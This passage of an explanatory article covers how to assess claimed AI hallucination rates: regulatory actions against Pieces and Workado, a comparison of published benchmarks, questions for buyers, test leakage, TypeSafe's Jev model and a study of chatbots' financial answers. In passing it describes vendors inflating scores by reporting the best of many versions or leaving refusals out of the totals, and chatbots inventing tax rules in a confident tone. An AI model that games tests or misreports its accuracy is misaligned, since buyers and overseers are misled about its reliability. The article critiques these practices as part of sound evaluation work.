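The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may advertise the effectiveness of its detectors only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it when making it. It must keep that evidence and report to the FTC on its compliance after a year. It also had to email its customers a letter the FTC drafted, which CyberScoop quotes: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." Like Pieces, Workado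 did not formally admit wrongdoing.

The Workado order requires a company to have its evidence before it advertises, while the most distinctive term of the Pieces settlement requires the company to explain its number. Buyers need both, because a clear explanation doesn't make up for a worthless test, and a hospital can make little use of good evidence if it can't tell what the vendor counted.

A claim like Pieces' is much easier to disprove than to prove. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 summaries would contain two or more severe errors only about 0.5% of the time. A regulator or a group of hospitals that found two in such a sample would have strong evidence against the claim, while the company would need to check 30 times as many summaries to support it.

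The rules still don't specify how much testing is enough. In May 2025 the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, its note on the Workado case, that standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing but would probably require information about how a company had trained and tested its model. Texas has also used the statute behind the Pieces settlement against much larger companies, including TikTok and Roblox. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) warns that the state can seek penalties for statewide harm without tying them to the number of consumers affected. The TikTok case concerns mature videos shown to minors, so it sets no standard for error rates, but it shows that an AI vendor should not expect every case under this law to end without a fine.

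## Questions to ask of a claimed hallucination rate

Pieces advertised a hallucination rate without explaining its method. Most other published figures come with at least some explanation, and differences in method often account for much of the gap between high and low rates. The table below compares nine of these published figures.

| Test and figure | What counts as an error | Total | Prompts | Grader | Who measured, and what they stood to gain |
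|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British persuasion study, 19% | A claim scoring 50 or less out of 100 for accuracy | All checkable claims | Arguments for 707 political positions | GPT-4o with web search | Researchers; striking results are easier to publish |
| EBU news study, 45% | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | All answers | 30 audience questions | 271 journalists | Broadcasters in dispute with AI companies |
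| NewsGuard, August 2025, 35% | Repeating a known falsehood | All prompts | Ten false claims, three prompts each | NewsGuard's own analysts | A company that sells help against misinformation |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini, 21% | A wrong answer | All questions | 4,326 short questions that GPT-4 found hard | A language model | Mostly current or former OpenAI staff |
| AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% | A wrong answer | Questions the model did not get right | Hard professional questions, no web search | A language model | A testing company; publicity for its rankings |
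| Vectara's old set, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.7% | A summary with an unsupported detail | Articles that every model summarised | 831 mostly short documents | Vectara's own model | A company that sells the grader |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2, below 1% | Probably a claim with a factual error | Probably all claims | Typical ChatGPT prompts in five subjects, web search on | A language model with web access | The model's developer |
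| Stanford legal study, 17–33% | A wrong answer, or one its source does not support | All questions | 202 deliberately hard questions | People with legal expertise | Academics; contradicting advertisements attracts attention |
| Pieces, below 0.001% | A "severe" error by the company's own classification | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained | The software's developer |

All three figures below 1% came from companies that sell the product or the grader, which is a reason to look closely but does not prove bias. Vectara's figure is low in large part because the articles were very short, and OpenAI's because OpenAI counted claims instead of whole answers.

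Much of the spread in published rates disappears when the figures count roughly the same thing. In the EBU study, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. GPT-5-mini answered 21% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, GPT-6.2 Astra got between 12% and 21% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong, and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the Stanford questions. The models and subjects differed, so the closeness is partly luck.

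The tests differ most in how they treat refusals. Artificial Analysis includes them in the total for its hallucination rate, Vectara leaves them out, and OpenAI does not report how often ChatGPT declined.

### Ten questions

It makes sense to ask these questions in order, because a sample size means little if nobody will define an error.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
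| 1. What exactly counts as an error? | A written rule with borderline examples | "Hallucinations" or "severe errors", with no definition |
| 2. Out of what total? | The numbers of right, wrong and declined answers | Only a percentage, or only a percentage reduction |
| 3. On whose questions, and did the testers choose them before the results? | A random sample of real tasks, fixed in advance | Questions that nobody describes, or a selection made afterwards |
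| 4. How does the rate treat refusals? | A separate figure, with a check for needless ones | Refusals count as successes or vanish from the total |
| 5. Who graded, and how did they check the grader? | Experts, or a program with published rates of missed errors and false alarms | The vendor's own program, with no comparison to people |
| 6. How many cases, and with what uncertainty? | The number of independent cases and a margin of error | A rate with two decimal places and no sample size |
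| 7. Which version, settings and tools, and are they the ones on sale? | The exact version, with the settings customers get | The best score at any setting |
| 8. Could the test have leaked into training? | New or private questions, with similar scores on old and new ones | An old public test and no check |
| 9. Can an outsider repeat it? | Public materials, or an independent auditor with access | No way for anyone else to check |
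| 10. What do the remaining errors cost, and will users notice them? | A breakdown by severity and a measured share that users catch | Advice to verify everything |

Few companies will have good answers to all ten questions. A weak answer about repeatability makes a figure less certain, but a figure has no clear meaning without a definition of hallucination and a total.

The question about graders should also cover whether the benchmark's official answers are correct. The Agentic Analyst, in *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, found that 2.2% of the official answers in the financial benchmark FinRetrieval were wrong, mostly through slips such as transposed digits. In another, BigFinanceBench, 12% of the public questions had problems, including a calculation that paid a fund's managers more than the fund had earned. A perfect model would be marked wrong on about 2% of FinRetrieval's questions,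 so the benchmark can't support a claimed hallucination rate of 0.5%.

An easy way to check a grader is to have it mark answers from an expert. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, did this with answers from a board-certified physician and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Their software gave the physician a considerably worse total hallucination score than the model. The physician had made many factual claims without citing sources, as doctors do when they talk to patients, and replied "med school" when asked what source could support the answers. The score therefore measured style, at least in part.

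### When a test leaks

A test leaks when a model trains on the test's questions and answers. Developers train models on copies of much of the public web, so a benchmark that has been online for a year may well be in the data. A model that has memorised the answers will get a low error rate on the test and a higher one on other questions. Web search can have the same effect, because the model may find the answers online during the test.

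Testers can avoid this by using material the models have not seen. Jan Spörer built a benchmark of 2,878 questions and answers about 480 company annual reports. According to the University of St.Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind*, the reports were not in the models' original training data. This protection lasts only until a newer model trains on them. Other testers keep some questions private. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* describes a test with 27 public questions, 450 available under licence and 450 held back.

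Anyone who suspects that the test questions have leaked can write new ones of the same kind. If a model gets 3% of the old questions wrong and 12% of the new ones, and experts find both sets equally hard, the 3% probably understates the model's error rate.

A company can also get a flattering score without seeing the test answers, by testing many versions and reporting the best. Norman and colleagues describe a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models, more than all the other entrants combined. Suppose a company tests 200 versions of a chatbot on the same 1,000 questions, and each has a true error rate of 10%. If their results vary independently, the best-scoring version will have a measured rate of about 7.4%, but its rate on new questions will be about 10%. In practice the versions would make many of the same errors, which would shrink the effect, but it is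 still worth asking a vendor how many versions it tried.

### A model that "can't" hallucinate

On 14 September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe launched Jev, a model that makes decisions inside other software. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the founder's launch post, says that Jev gives up generating text and "can't" hallucinate. A customer's software sends Jev information and a set of questions, and Jev returns a choice or a score with probabilities attached (Botmonster Tech, *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how*, 2026).

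A claimed hallucination rate depends on what counts as an error. Jev can't invent a court case, because it can't write the name of one. But suppose accounting software uses Jev to check whether an invoice is a duplicate, and Jev wrongly picks "yes", giving it a probability of 97%. The software then acts on a plausible falsehood, just as a person might after reading one. *TypeSafe AI Jev* (Neely, 2026) calls the promise "close to a definitional guarantee", which seems right.

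The promise is based on Jev's design rather than a measurement, so there is no total, prompt set, grader or sample size to examine, and no test that could have leaked. It does apply to the model that customers can try, which is in early access. Jev's closest equivalent to a refusal is a low confidence score, which the customer's software can use to pass a case to a person. A buyer should check that the score falls when a document is missing and the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no".

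Almeida promises "receipts" for the post's larger claims about speed and intelligence, but Botmonster Tech reports that TypeSafe published no model card (a document describing a model and its tests), weights or public benchmark scores. Outsiders can still run their own tests, and developers created more than 3,000 projects exploring Jev within five days.

Mistakes could be serious, because software can act on a decision at once and a reviewer has no explanation to read. Neely, who advises companies on AI, warns that losing the explanation removes the closest thing to an audit trail. He accepts, though, that a model's written reasoning was never a faithful record of how it reached an answer. Botmonster Tech reports that, according to TypeSafe's own documentation, Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, so it could easily give a wrong answer about whether an invoice is overdue.

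A more useful claim would give Jev's accuracy at each level of confidence. If Jev assigns a probability of about 90% to each of 200 decisions and 180 are right, a customer can rely on that probability. If only 140 are right, Jev is badly overconfident, even though it has not written a false sentence.

### The chatbots that failed 57% of financial questions

The same month, trade publications reported that chatbots usually get financial questions wrong. Professional Adviser's headline was *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). The number comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn's public summary mentions 18 popular models, 121 questions and "mistakes 57% of the time". The result looks rather different in light of the fuller description of the method in Randall's *AI chatbots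 give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026).

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. More than half of the failures were omissions. The last column below is calculated from the published shares, assuming that each failure belongs to one category:

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
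| Left out something required | 55.5% | ≈32% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | ≈3.5% |
| Used out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | ≈1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | ≈21% |

About a quarter of all answers therefore failed for some reason other than an omission. That is still a poor result, and leaving out a deadline can do as much harm as getting it wrong. But these figures do not show that most answers contained false statements, although "inaccurate 57% of the time" suggests it. All-or-nothing marking is harsh on long answers in any test. In the mostly private benchmark that AllMind describes, the leading model scored 60.6% with partial credit and 50.9% when every part had to be right.

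Saturn's headline figure covers all the answers from 17 current models and excludes a retired one. Free versions failed 63% of the time and paid versions 49%, which implies about ten free models and seven paid ones. A different mix of free and paid models would have changed the average. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time, and the worst free one, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%.

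Saturn wrote questions on subjects such as pensions, student loans and inheritance tax. The models failed 88% of the hard ones, and according to Professional Adviser some failed 99%. Strict marking explains the high headline figure better than the hard questions do. The models also failed 46% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation. If the medium questions were no easier than those, the hard ones made up at most about a quarter of the set.

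The consumer organisation Which? gave five free AI tools 15 common questions based on search trends. These better reflect what people ask, but 15 questions are too few to rank the tools. Saturn's summary does not state whether the company finalised its questions before seeing any results.

Refusals presumably failed too, because "ask a financial adviser" would not contain the required figures. This scoring is fair to a user who needs an answer, but it gives a chatbot that declines to answer the same score as one that invents a tax rule.

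The public summary credits a "domain team" with the testing but does not identify the graders or give their rate of agreement. It also does not state whether the chatbots could search the web, which could matter a great deal for tax rules that change every year. The full report may include these details, and Saturn offers it to people who provide their name, email address and company.

Saturn marked more than 10,000 answers, but they covered only 121 questions, each run five times. Claude Opus 5's pass rate of 61% has a margin of error of about 4 points if the five runs were independent, and about 9 points if every run of a question had the same result. Newer models have come out since the test. The best free result, a failure rate of 56%, came from GPT-5.6 Luna at its "max" setting, which free users may not get by default.

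Leakage would have made the chatbots look better, so it is not much of a worry here. Saturn, however, benefits if they look worse, because its customers are advisers who compete with free chatbots. It would help to know how those advisers would score under the same marking rule.

Some of the errors could be expensive. *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, summarises a *Financial Times* report on the study. Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension rule in a way that could have cost a user £17,500 in tax, and one model invented a rule that borrowers who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Randall notes that wrong answers had the same authoritative tone as right ones, so many users would not notice the errors. Sarah Coles of the investment company AJ Bell said that clients had asked some advisers whether acting on an AI's odd suggestion had done any damage.

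Losses from following a chatbot's financial advice are hard to count. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 this way, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026). Pearl.com, which ran the survey, is a platform for professional services, so it gains if people distrust chatbots. An investment can also lose money even when the advice was sensible.

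Saturn's study is good evidence that chatbots often leave out something an expert would include, but much weaker evidence about how often they state falsehoods.

### A test on the buyer's own tasks

A buyer can test products on their own questions instead of relying on other people's. Suppose an accountancy firm is choosing between two assistants to draft replies to clients' tax questions.

1. Pick 100 questions at random from last year's emails and remove the clients' details. Add ten that nobody could answer from the information given, and report those separately.
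2. Before running either product, write down the correct answers and the rules for "wrong", "incomplete" and "serious".
3. Run both products with the settings and documents that staff will use. Repeat 20 of the questions on another day to see whether the answers change.
4. Mix in some replies that the firm's own accountants wrote. Have two people grade everything without knowing who or what wrote it, and a third settle disagreements.
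5. Record the number of right, wrong, incomplete and declined answers for each product and for the accountants.

Grading 100 replies from each product twice takes about 67 hours at ten minutes per reply. That is a lot of time for a small firm, but the firm would lose much more by choosing badly. The accountants' own replies are worth including because they show what the software would replace.

Suppose product A gets 12 of the 100 questions wrong and product B gets six wrong. B's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Because both products answered the same questions, the firm should look at the ones where only one of them failed. If A alone failed ten and B alone failed four, that is like getting ten heads in 14 coin tosses. A fair coin has an 18% chance of giving a split at least that uneven, so the firm has only weak evidence that B is better. It could test both products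 on more questions or choose on price.

The firm also needs to know how many errors its staff would catch. It can slip some of the wrong drafts into the normal review and count how many get through. If B makes six errors per 100 replies and staff catch four, two reach clients. If each of those costs £600 to put right, the average cost is £12 per reply. If B saves 15 minutes of work per reply, worth £15, and checking costs £5, the firm loses £2 on each reply. If staff caught five of the six errors, it would gain £4.

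The firm should keep the questions and answers private so that it can reuse them when the vendor updates the model, and it should check whether the vendor trains on customers' inputs. A hundred questions can't reveal rare but disastrous errors, but they will show whether the product fails often on the firm's own work, which a public leaderboard may not.

### Open tests and the case for secrecy

Many buyers can't afford even a small test, and having every firm write its own is wasteful. Norman and colleagues propose shared, repeatable benchmarks for specific fields. Developers could run the tests themselves while building a model, and the questions, code and scores would be public. Experts in the field would help write the questions from the start instead of reviewing the results at the end.

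Santa Clara University's *Detecting journalistic sourcing at scale* tests whether models can identify the sources in news articles. Its 646 human annotations of 43 articles are public, along with the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring code, so anyone who doubts a score can recalculate it.

Norman and colleagues reject the objection that experts are too expensive, because training a model costs far more and many teams can reuse the experts' work. The arithmetic supports them, since 1,000 questions would cost $150,000 if an expert charged $300 an hour and spent half an hour on each. But they go too far in calling expertise "evergreen", because tax and voting rules change often and somebody would have to keep paying to update the answers.

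They also doubt that competition will produce enough open tests, since a company that publishes a good one helps its rivals. Companies do publish benchmarks, but they sometimes have a stake in the results. The Agentic Analyst describes a financial benchmark from the company Samaya. On its leaderboard, Samaya's own model beat the leading general models at a fraction of the cost.

Official guidance is much less demanding than this proposal. NIST's framework for generative AI advises organisations not to extrapolate from narrow or anecdotal tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use, though an ordinary chatbot is not usually classed as high-risk. The Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain its metrics, and the FTC's order requires Workado to have evidence for its claims. None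 of these sets a minimum sample size or requires a company to publish its grader's error rate, so a vendor could comply and still leave half of the ten questions unanswered.

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test private. Public questions leak into training data, and a developer under pressure may tune a model to them. Realistic tests often contain patients' records, clients' letters or private conversations, and removing the names may not hide who they concern. But secrecy also makes faults harder to find. The Agentic Analyst could find the faults in BigFinanceBench's public questions because outsiders could read them. If a private test has the same faults, only its owner can find them, and the owner may not check.

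Testers can avoid most of this conflict by treating the method and the questions separately. A company can publish its definition of an error, its counts, its grader's error rate and its settings without revealing any questions. It can release a random sample of the questions so that outsiders can judge their quality, keep the rest for future tests, and replace the released ones. If even a sample would expose somebody's medical history, an independent auditor can check the questions instead.
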